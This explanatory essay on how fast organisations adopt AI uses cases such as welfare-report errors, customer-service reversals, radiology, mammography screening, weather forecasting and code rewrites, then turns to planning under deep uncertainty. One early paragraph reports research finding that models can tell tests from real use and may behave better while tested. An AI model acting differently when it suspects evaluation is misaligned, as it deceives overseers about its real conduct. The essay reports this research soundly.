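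A person who checks AI output may catch a smaller share of the errors as the output improves. Suppose one draft letter in ten contains an error, and an official who keeps finding errors reads closely enough to catch 95% of them, so 0.5% of the office's letters go out with an error. A better model then cuts the errors to one draft in a hundred. The official now rarely finds anything, reads faster and catches only half of them. The office still sends out errors in 0.5% of its letters, although the model makes a tenth as many.

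Professional reviewers can miss even errors that are easy to check. In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to write a report on the system that enforces welfare rules. The report the department published in July 2025 contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment and references to academic papers that don't exist, apparently generated by AI, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). Neither the firm nor the department had noticed the errors. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found them and alerted the media.

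Published correspondence from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations shows that a senior official forwarded a journalist's enquiry about the errors to Deloitte and asked for an answer the same day. A corrected report appeared in early October. Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, or about 22% of the price.

The AI system may also behave differently in a test than in use. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor of METR examined 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of what models can do. They reported in November 2026 that recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. This matters most when testing for misconduct, such as using access rights that nobody granted, because a model that suspects a test could behave better until the test is over.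 It gives less reason to doubt a supplier's score on old permit files, since suspecting a test doesn't help a model understand the building code.

### Two reversals in customer service

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI "voice bot", but it reversed the decision in August. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank had claimed that the bot was reducing calls. Staff told the union that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

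The union was a party to the dispute, but the bank conceded that the jobs were not redundant. A bank spokesperson told HRD, in *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The voice bot may not have worked badly, but the bank misjudged how much work would be left for people.

The Swedish payments company Klarna introduced an AI customer service agent in 2024, laid off workers and stopped hiring for more than a year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with lower quality (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began testing a new group of remote human agents and promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

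Klarna kept giving its AI more work, although many people remember it as a company that tried AI and went back to humans. It planned to use the new human agents to replace the few thousand it already employed through contractors, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. In November, Customer Experience Dive (2025) reported Siemiatkowski as saying that the AI was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million. These are the company's own figures, given to investors. If they are roughly right, Klarna's use of AI grew by about a fifth while the company reversed its policy on hiring people.

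A forecaster who had predicted in 2024 that Klarna would regret its policy and that AI would handle more of the company's customer service every year would have been right on both counts.

### Do 95% of company pilots fail?

The best-known figure about abandoned projects comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), published in July 2025 by the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. They had reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences.

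The figure comes from a chart that follows organisations from first interest to success, separately for general chatbots and for tools built for a particular task. The last row here is calculated from the others.

| Share of organisations | General chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented them | 40% | 5% |
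| Successes as a share of pilots | 80% | 25% |

Only 20% of organisations had piloted a task-specific tool, and 5% had succeeded with one, which is a quarter of those that ran a pilot. The other 95% includes organisations that never ran a pilot, so it isn't a failure rate for pilots. For general chatbots, four out of five organisations that ran a pilot went on to use them successfully.

The definition of success is also unclear. For task-specific tools, success meant that users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The summary reports the absence of such remarks as "zero return". BigDATAwire objects that this counts pilots with some benefit as failures. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) criticises the chart for not giving its sample sizes. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations, it represents about three of them,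 and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

Timing may also have lowered the count of successful pilots. The research ran from January to June 2025, and Challapally and colleagues found that large companies needed nine months or more to move from a pilot to full use. Many pilots still running in June could have succeeded later.

Challapally and colleagues blame the failures mainly on tools that don't learn from feedback. This explanation fits other evidence about continual learning, but the people they asked rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the most frequent obstacle, followed by poor output. NANDA, which published the paper, also has an interest in the diagnosis, because the paper recommends NANDA's technology as part of the solution.

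Investors nevertheless treated the study as a verdict on AI in general, which Fortune (2025) considered a misreading. A narrower, more believable claim is that most organisations that tried a specialised AI tool in early 2025 had gained little from it by the middle of that year. An IBM survey from about the same time found that 25% of AI projects delivered the promised return. This matches the 25% in the table, but the match may be a coincidence because the two studies define success differently.

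Work can change even when an organisation abandons its AI project. Challapally and colleagues found that about 40% of companies had bought a subscription to a language model, but workers at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. If the permit office cancels its AI system, some officials may keep drafting decisions with a chatbot at home, and a survey of AI projects would record only the cancellation.

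### Which of these failures could anyone have foreseen?

Deloitte's failure was the easiest to predict. In a case that became famous, a federal judge in New York had fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 over a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. It was a safe prediction that some consultants' reports would also contain invented sources, though nobody could have known that Deloitte's would be one of them. A junior employee could have looked up every reference in a day or two.

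If the union is right, the Commonwealth Bank's own call records already showed that the work was not shrinking, and the bank could have confirmed this without knowing anything about AI by counting calls for a few more weeks before the announcement. Klarna's case is harder to judge from outside. Siemiatkowski's explanation suggests that the company tracked cost more closely than quality, but a comparison of human and AI answers in 2024 might have found good results on simple questions and revealed problems only later, on difficult ones.

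De la Fuente and colleagues chose the states for their voting test partly because recent changes in the law made outdated answers likely. It was much harder to predict how each model would do. An election office could not have predicted from States United's clean result for ChatGPT and Google in February that DeepSeek would rely on outdated information in 20% of its English answers in June.

In all four cases, known types of error or available data gave some warning of what could go wrong, but no basis for estimating how likely it was or when it would happen. Nor can we estimate a failure rate from these cases, since they became public only because somebody had a reason to look. Rudge knew the legal literature, the union was defending jobs, and the election researchers had set out to find errors. Most office work attracts no such attention. An applicant can appeal if the permit office wrongly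 refuses a permit, but if it approves an unsafe staircase, the error may go unnoticed until there is a fire.

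## Why do some organisations change years after AI could do the task, and others at once?

An organisation can also change sooner if it learns of its errors sooner. Unlike the permit office, a weather service knows within days whether its forecast was right. Radiology and weather forecasting both work with digital data, and in both fields researchers announced AI that matched or beat the established method on standard tests. Europe's main weather centre put such a system into daily service about two years later. American hospitals have been buying AI for radiology since the 1990s and now employ more radiologists than ever.

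### Hinton's advice

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Hinton thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though The New Republic also quotes him as saying it might take ten. The economist Gans, who was in the audience, separates the prediction that AI would take over diagnosis, on which Hinton was an expert, from the advice about training. That advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how hospitals get paid and how many scans doctors order. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton later said he had been talking only about image analysis.

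The ten years have now passed. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown about 10% since 2016 and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, a fifth of them for more than 60 days. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology employment will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, adds that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of about 600 radiologic technologists. This is weaker evidence against Hinton, because technologists operate the scanners and don't interpret the images.

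Hospitals had plenty of AI products to choose from. By the end of 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had authorised 1,430 devices with AI, 1,094 of them for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The total had passed 1,600 by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026).

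### Why American hospitals still hire radiologists

Most of these devices do very little of a radiologist's work. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* explains that a typical tool looks for one finding in one kind of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. About 60% of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. A tool's accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points outside the hospital that supplied its training data. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University thinks detection tools can slow radiologists down, because somebody has to sort out such false alarms.

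The tools are becoming broader. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a system that marks many kinds of suspected abnormality on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). In November Harrison.ai announced that its software for drafting whole reports had received a "breakthrough" designation, which gives a developer closer contact with the regulator but not permission to sell. As of June, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

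Better tools would still face legal obstacles. The FDA demands much more evidence for software that works without a physician than for software that assists one. Mousa reports that makers of autonomous tools must show that their software will refuse any scan it can't handle, such as a blurred one. Many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that no physician has reviewed. Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let AI read scans alone would therefore save the radiologist's time but lose the fee and possibly its insurance cover. The head of New York City's public hospitals believes that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion piece that disagrees with that view. If the view is right, these rules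 are already holding the change back, and a forecast based on test scores would get the date wrong.

Payment can also lead organisations to adopt a technology too early. The FDA approved an older kind of software for detecting breast cancer in 1998, and in 2001 Medicare began paying radiologists $7 more per mammogram (a breast X-ray) if they used it. By 2010 they were using it for about 74% of American mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms had found that clinics with the software performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer, and Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. Mousa uses this case to warn about test results, but it also shows that a system can spread rapidly without working well.

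Demand explains much of the remaining difference in timing. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Even if AI had taken over all of that work, each radiologist could have handled at most 1/0.64, or about 1.56 times, as many cases. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, which would have used up almost half of that extra capacity. Some radiologists work from home and do little but read scans. If reading took 90% of their time, the same AI would let each of them handle ten times as many cases, so their jobs could change long before those of radiologists in hospitals.

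Reading scans faster may increase demand for them. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. Mousa found no layoffs as a result. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%, partly because doctors order more scans when results come back sooner. Demand can't grow forever, but nobody knows how many more scans doctors would order if reading them cost almost nothing.

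### The Swedish mammography trial

AI has changed radiologists' work more in Europe's breast cancer screening programmes, many of which require two radiologists to read every mammogram. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women either to this procedure or to one with AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software first estimated the risk of cancer in each scan. One radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk scans, and two read the high-risk scans.

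Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

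Interim results from 2023 had shown that the radiologists in Malmö did 44% less reading. Almost all of this saving came from the new procedure. About 90% of the scans went to a single reader, so 100 scans needed 90 + 2 × 10 = 110 readings instead of 200, which is 45% fewer. An American clinic could not save time this way with the same software, because one radiologist usually reads each mammogram there, and removing that reader would require approval for the software to read scans autonomously.

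The saving also depends on the step after the reading, when radiologists call back women with suspicious scans for further examination. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that if a screening programme's recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, its radiologists would need 10.8 working years for these examinations instead of 6.2. That increase is larger than the time saved by replacing one of the two readers with AI, and a hospital that timed only the reading would miss it. In the Swedish interim results, the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, so most of the time saved was kept.

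The trial enrolled its first women in 2021, and the final results came almost five years later because the researchers had to wait for cancers to appear between screenings. A health service that waited for these results was judging software already several years old. Other health services did not wait. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading in Denmark's screening programme by 33.5%, and that a study of AI in routine use in Germany covered 463,094 women.

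### How weather forecasting changed in two years

Weather centres traditionally forecast the weather by solving the equations of physics on a supercomputer. In 2021 Martin Schultz and colleagues wrote in *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* that AI might one day replace this method, but only after several fundamental breakthroughs.

It took about two years. In 2023 researchers at Huawei published Pangu-Weather, and Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind published GraphCast in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*. GraphCast learned from 39 years of past weather, with no physical equations programmed into it. It was more accurate than the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), widely considered the best in the world, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast length. It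 produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip.

The ECMWF started running outside AI models every day in 2023 and published their forecasts next to its own. That October it released the first version of its own AI model, the AIFS. It made the AIFS fully operational 16 months later, on 25 February 2025. In July 2025 it added a version that produces 50 slightly different forecasts to show the range of likely weather. By the centre's own figures, the AIFS beat the physics-based model by up to 20% on some measures, such as the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In December 2025 the American weather service put its own AI models, based on GraphCast, into operation.

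The ECMWF could move so fast because it already had a way to compare forecasting systems. Within a few months, its staff had a better comparison than the Swedish researchers could get in five years. The centre forecasts next Thursday's temperature in thousands of places, then compares each forecast with that day's measurements from thermometers, balloons and satellites. It can start the old and new models from the same conditions on the same day, so any difference in their errors comes from the models, not the weather. It can also test a new model on years of weather records within days.

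Running both systems together also made the decision less risky, because meteorologists could find out whether the AI was better without switching off the physics-based model. The AI needed so little computing power that the trial added almost nothing to costs. If one system's forecast looked odd, meteorologists could check it against the other's.

A less useful forecast can still get a better daily score. Suppose a storm with winds of 40 metres a second will hit one of two towns, each with a 50% chance, leaving the other calm. A forecast that picks one town has an average squared error of 800 per town, because it is perfect half the time and off by 40 in both towns the other half. A forecast of 20 metres a second for both towns is always off by 20, so its squared error is 400, and it scores better even though it doesn't predict a violent storm in either town. In *The Rise of Data-Driven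 Weather Forecasting* (2024), Zied Ben Bouallègue and colleagues at the ECMWF found this kind of fault in Pangu-Weather. Its overall accuracy was similar to that of the physics-based model, but its forecasts were too smooth and its tropical cyclones too weak. The ECMWF trained the version with 50 forecasts on a different score, which doesn't improve when forecasts are blurred in this way.

The ECMWF entered 2026 running its AI system, the AIFS, alongside its older physics-based model. The older model divides the world into squares about 9 kilometres wide, compared with about 30 kilometres for the AIFS. The AIFS also starts each forecast from a picture of the present weather that the older system helps to produce. AI has transformed how forecasts are calculated, but it has changed the meteorologist's job much less. National weather services still employ people to interpret the forecasts and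 issue warnings.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Software companies were even faster to change how they rewrite large working programs in another programming language. Engineers had long avoided such rewrites, which could take years and bring back old faults. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved its roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days. Engineer's Codex reported in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026) that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, at an AI cost of about $120,000. One engineer did most of the work of directing the AI, with a team in support, and estimated that the rebuild would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

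No person could have checked the new version of Bun by reading it. The port covered almost 49,000 lines a day, and someone reading one line a second for eight hours would get through 28,800. But the new version had to do what the old one already did, so AI could check it with the automatic tests that engineers had written for the old one over the years. It could run them after every change and fix whatever failed. In the permit office's calculation, this would reduce the human time for checking a draft almost to zero, so even a system that often made mistakes could save a lot of time.

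| | Mammograms in Sweden | Forecasts at the ECMWF | Rewriting Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the result | Cancers that doctors diagnose later | Measured weather | Tests written for the old version |
| Time until errors show | Up to two years | Up to 15 days | Usually minutes |
| Who has to agree | Regulators, health authorities and radiologists | The centre and the states that fund it | The project's own engineers |
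| If the new system fails | A patient may go untreated | The old forecast is still available | The old program is still available |

The table suggests why the three changes took such different amounts of time, but three cases can't show which row matters most, because the conditions improve together from left to right. The rewrites are also unusual among software tasks because they had an old version to copy and existing tests. A new product has neither, so a company can't infer from Bun how soon AI will design its next product.

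### What has to change besides the technology

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David described how slowly factories switched from steam to electricity. In 1899, almost two decades after the first public power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly another twenty years to reach half. A steam engine had driven all the machines in a factory through long shafts and belts, and many owners at first just replaced it with a large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But that meant building a new factory, which few owners would do while the old one still made money.

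Economists call such spending complementary investment. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson show how this investment can make a useful technology look like a failure. Suppose two of the permit office's ten officials spend a year putting old files in order and writing down unwritten rules. The office decides 3,200 applications that year instead of 4,000, so its measured productivity falls by 20%. From the second year, AI that uses these records lets the ten officials decide up to 5,000 a year, and they clear the backlog of 800 from the first year in about ten months. A council that evaluated the project after twelve months would see only the loss and might cancel it.

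Weather centres had made most of this investment before AI arrived. The ECMWF had collected observations for decades and turned them into a consistent record of past weather, which Huawei and Google used to train their models. The permit office has decades of files too, but nobody has recorded which decisions turned out well.

The measured benefits of AI shrink as the setting becomes more realistic. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found productivity gains of about 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments at real workplaces, with generally smaller gains in studies of ordinary use. They attribute part of this decline to the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work. With AI, open-source developers, who can mostly choose their own tasks, shifted their time from managing projects to writing code. In traditional companies, individual workers often became more productive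 while the organisation hardly changed.

### What German tax advisers did with a forecast

Managers' beliefs are another possible cause of delay. Lee (2026), in *Position*, lists them with cost, data and workers' acceptance among the factors that determine whether a company uses an AI capability. If the only obstacle is that employers don't know what computers can do, telling them should change their plans.

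In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar tested this with tax advisers in Germany. Between November 2024 and April 2025, they asked 1,736 advisers, most of whom ran small firms, what share of the core tasks in four occupations computers could already do. They then showed three-quarters of the advisers, chosen at random, the estimates for some or all of these occupations from the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency. The last column gives the average change among those who saw all four estimates.

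| Occupation | Institute's estimate | Advisers who had guessed lower | Rise in their estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

The new information raised the advisers' forecasts of profit growth by 2.6 percentage points and of wage growth by only 0.3. It also made them about five percentage points more likely to plan further training for their staff. But Brüll and colleagues found no effect on plans to hire or dismiss people over the next three years, or on the firms' actual job advertisements.

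The advisers may have had good reasons. Many firms couldn't find enough clerks, as there were more than 3.5 vacancies for each unemployed clerk. Only licensed advisers may make certain filings, and official schedules set many fees, so a firm gains more from serving extra clients with the same staff than from cutting staff. Some advisers said that clients want to talk to a person, and that some clients hand over a year's receipts in a shoebox.

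The institute's estimate for clerks also shows that such figures reveal little about timing. It counts the tasks that computers could do in principle and weights each core task equally. Clerks score 100% largely because of ordinary accounting software that existed before generative AI, so firms had for years employed people in an occupation that was fully automatable on paper. The experiment is weaker evidence about what would happen if employers changed their minds completely, since their estimates rose by only 9 to 13 points. Only about 2% of the advisers the researchers emailed ended up in the sample.

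### How many organisations use AI?

Published figures for AI use range from a few per cent to more than half because they count different things. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey that found a quarter of American businesses use AI. That survey counts firms, most of which are small, and the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) counts people instead, and reports that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily.

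Other figures come closer to measuring whether work has changed. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies report some effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as in its previous survey. This is higher than the Census Bureau's share of firms that use AI at all, probably because McKinsey hears mostly from larger companies. Size mattered among the tax advisers too, where more than two-thirds of firms with up to three employees never used generative AI, compared with 39% of those with more than eleven. By LEAP's count, AI helped with only about 6% of tasks at the end of 2025.

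None of these surveys measures how many tasks AI has transformed. If each official in the permit office asked a chatbot one question every few months, Gallup's survey would count all ten as users, though the city would still issue permits exactly as before.

### Will capable agents remove the delays?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, though they don't expect its effects to be small. They expect the speed to depend mainly on how quickly people make the changes needed to use AI products, rather than on how quickly AI methods advance or new products are built on them. They also think caution is often justified where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When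 outside researchers tested the tool in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Today's AI needs a lot of work before a company can use it, but an agent that could join like a new remote employee would need very little. It could read the company's documents, use its existing software and ask colleagues when it was stuck, so it would not require the kind of redesign David described in factories. Companies might therefore skip the slow reorganisation around weaker tools, and the economic effect could come suddenly.

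Change can be slow for reasons other than institutions. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, expected it to take about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, mainly because of the computing power required and the messiness of real jobs. Erdil estimated that wages for such work total roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide. If the chip maker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its long-run rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years, but Erdil thought growth would slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000. The leading AI companies' revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and July 2026.

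The cases in this section partly support both sides. The rewrites of Bun and GitHub's software show that agents can remove a delay that engineers had taken for granted. Weather forecasting changed in about two years without agents, so AI doesn't always take decades to spread, even in public institutions. But agents could not have made cancers appear sooner in the Swedish trial, and better AI doesn't change who may sign a medical report.

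How much AI can shorten the delay therefore depends largely on what the delay consists of. Suppose the permit office would need ten years to let AI decide cases: four to connect software, sort files and train staff, and six to change the statute and wait for the courts to rule on the first disputes. If agents did the technical work ten times as fast, the change would still take 6.4 years. If the technical work took eight of the ten years, the same agents would cut the total to 2.8 years. The city's lawyers could probably estimate the legal part better than any AI expert, although they could not know whether the council would vote for the change.

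## How can an organisation plan when it cannot trust the odds?

The permit office has to hire officials and sign software contracts before it knows how the council will vote on automated decisions or how well AI will handle hard cases. The textbook method is to estimate the probability of each possible future, use those probabilities to calculate each plan's average cost, and choose the plan with the lowest. An insurer can do this because it has data on thousands of past fires. The permit office faces deep uncertainty, which means it has no reliable way to set the probabilities, and its advisers might put the chance of rapid change anywhere from 10% to 70%.

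People who plan reservoirs, flood defences and armed forces have had the same problem for decades, and they have developed methods that consider the odds last rather than first. Planners list the plans they could adopt and work out in which futures each would go wrong. They then ask how likely those futures would have to be to change the choice.

### Three plans for the permit office

Suppose the office is choosing among three plans for the next five years. Under plan A, it hires officials as usual. Under plan B, it signs a five-year contract with an AI supplier and doesn't replace officials who leave. Under plan C, it signs one-year contracts and keeps enough officials in training to take the work back.

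The table shows what each plan would cost in three possible futures. In the first, AI changes little. In the second, it rapidly takes over most decisions. In the third, it takes over but then has to be withdrawn, for example because a court rules against the system or the supplier goes bankrupt. Costs are in millions over five years. The figures in brackets show regret, which is how much more a plan costs than the cheapest plan for that future.

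| Plan | Little change | Rapid takeover | Takeover, then withdrawal | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hire as usual | 50 (0) | 50 (25) | 50 (0) | 25 |
| B: long AI contract | 70 (20) | 25 (0) | 90 (40) | 40 |
| C: short contracts, trained staff | 55 (5) | 32 (7) | 58 (8) | 8 |

Plan B is expensive if little changes, because the office pays for a system it can barely use and still needs most of its officials. It costs even more after a withdrawal, because the office has to rebuild its staff from scratch. Plan C always costs a little more than the cheapest plan.

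One way to choose without probabilities is to pick the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest, which is C. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of models used in climate policy, describes this rule and a simpler one, picking the plan with the best worst case. That would be A, which never costs more than 50 million. According to the survey, worst-case rules are often too conservative, and by choosing A, the office would give up a saving of 18 to 25 million if AI took over. Someone who looked only at the best case would choose B. The right rule depends on how much risk the city is willing to take.

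The office can also work out how likely a rapid takeover would have to be for each plan to be cheapest on average. If *p* is the chance of a rapid takeover and the other two futures are equally likely, plan A costs 50 on average, plan B costs 80 − 55*p* and plan C costs 56.5 − 24.5*p*.

| Chance of rapid takeover | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 74.5 | 54.1 |
| 20% | 50 | 69 | 51.6 |
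| 50% | 50 | 52.5 | 44.3 |
| 90% | 50 | 30.5 | 34.5 |

Plan A is cheapest if the chance is below about 27%, plan B if it is above about 77%, and plan C in between. The office therefore needs to know only which of these ranges the chance falls in. Two advisers who put the chance at 35% and 70% should both recommend plan C.

The assumption that the other two futures are equally likely matters fairly little. However the remaining probability is split between them, the lower boundary lies between 22% and 31% and the upper one between 68% and 82%. Mistakes near a boundary also cost little. If the true chance is 20%, choosing C costs the office 1.6 million more on average than choosing A, whereas choosing B costs 19 million more.

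### Testing plans in thousands of futures

Real plans have to account for more than three possible futures. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, applies the same reasoning to thousands of them. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents it as an alternative to planning for a single best estimate.

Part of the background to robust decision making was an argument at RAND in 1982. While a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the people who ran RAND's combat simulations to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their models gave insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the models' predictions. One answer, from robust decision making, is that an imperfect model can still show which assumptions a plan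 depends on.

The method has five steps:

1. The people affected by a decision agree on their goals, the plans to compare, the uncertain factors and a model that connects them.
2. Analysts run each plan through the model in a large number of futures.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures in which a plan meets its goals from those in which it fails.
4. Everyone compares what the plans gain and lose under those conditions.
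5. They use the comparison to design better plans, and test these in turn.

The American government and seven states used this method for the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. In a study published in 2012, they ran a model of the river through 23,508 futures that combined different river flows, levels of demand and operating rules. One goal was to keep the water level of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. They found that the existing way of managing the river was likely to miss this goal if the river's long-term average flow fell below about 18.5 cubic kilometres a year and the flow also averaged below about 16 during an eight-year drought. The states could use this result without agreeing on a climate forecast, because they could all measure the river's flow.

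The study then tested plans that change over time. Each year in the model, a manager checked the levels of two reservoirs and the last five years of river flow, and started the next water-saving or supply project if they fell below a set threshold. Evan Bloom, who extended the study in 2015, found that leaving everything as it was caused high regret in dry futures, as did building everything at once in wet ones. The plans with thresholds did reasonably well in both. No threshold was best in every future, because acting earlier prevented more shortages but cost more. In many of the driest futures, none of the available projects was enough, so even the most robust plan could fail.

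The permit office could do a small version of this in a spreadsheet. If it picked a low, middle and high value for each of five uncertain quantities, such as the time needed to check a draft and the yearly price of the software, it would have 243 possible futures in which to test each plan. It might find that plan C does badly mainly when the price of one-year contracts rises sharply. It could then try to negotiate a limit on price increases, which would be more useful than another opinion on when AI will be ready.

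### Changing course along the way

Robust decision making is mostly a way to test plans, while adaptive pathways is a method for deciding in what order to do things and when to switch. It came partly from the Netherlands, where new national climate scenarios in 2006 forced water planners to revise every plan based on the old ones. Planners began to ask first how much change a measure could cope with, and only then when that much change might come. A dike built high enough for a one-metre rise in sea level is still high enough for that rise when new forecasts change its expected date.

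*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) turned this idea into a full planning method. Planners define success and find the conditions under which the present arrangements would stop achieving it. They do the same for each measure that could come next, and map the possible sequences, like a metro map that shows where to change lines. Then they choose the first steps, the later options to keep open and the signs to watch.

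London's flood plan works this way. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, every five years the agency checks signs such as sea level, the condition of flood defences and the number of homes, and every ten years it updates the plan. According to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the first full update, in 2023, moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also moved the deadline for choosing a successor to the barrier from 2050 to 2040, because the new system has to work by 2070 and the agency wanted more time for planning and approval. The review also corrected an error by cutting the estimated loss of tidal habitat from 1,200 hectares to 598.

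The Environment Agency originally favoured two of the options for the Thames Barrier, but the review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were now much closer, so the agency kept them all open. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven. Keeping options open costs money. The agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole plan, including land for future defences, at about £16.2 billion up to 2100, an estimate that has risen by about 50% since 2012.

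An organisation can also plan by keeping its options open. It lists the decisions that would be hard to reverse, identifies which later choices each would rule out, and asks what it would cost to preserve the valuable ones. It should also set a date for giving up an option that it no longer needs. Engineers made the Tagus bridge in Lisbon, which opened in 1966, strong enough to carry a railway later, and trains first crossed it in 1999. If nobody had built the railway, the extra steel would have been wasted.

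Trained officials are the permit office's equivalent of the extra steel. They cost money every year, so keeping them is worthwhile only if there is a real chance that the office will need them. A pathway for the office might start with AI that drafts letters. The next step could be AI that decides shed and fence permits, or software that checks plans while architects draw them. Both need well-organised files, so the office can organise them now without choosing between the two options.

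It is hard to say how much better organisations do with these methods. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) mapped 355 studies and examined 238 in detail, according to PreventionWeb, so planners clearly find the approach useful. But *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (2025), a review of ten years of practice in New Zealand, still describes a gap between knowing about climate risks and acting before they arrive. London's largest decision isn't due until 2040, so nobody can yet judge how well the plan handled it.

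### Spreading work over early and late dates

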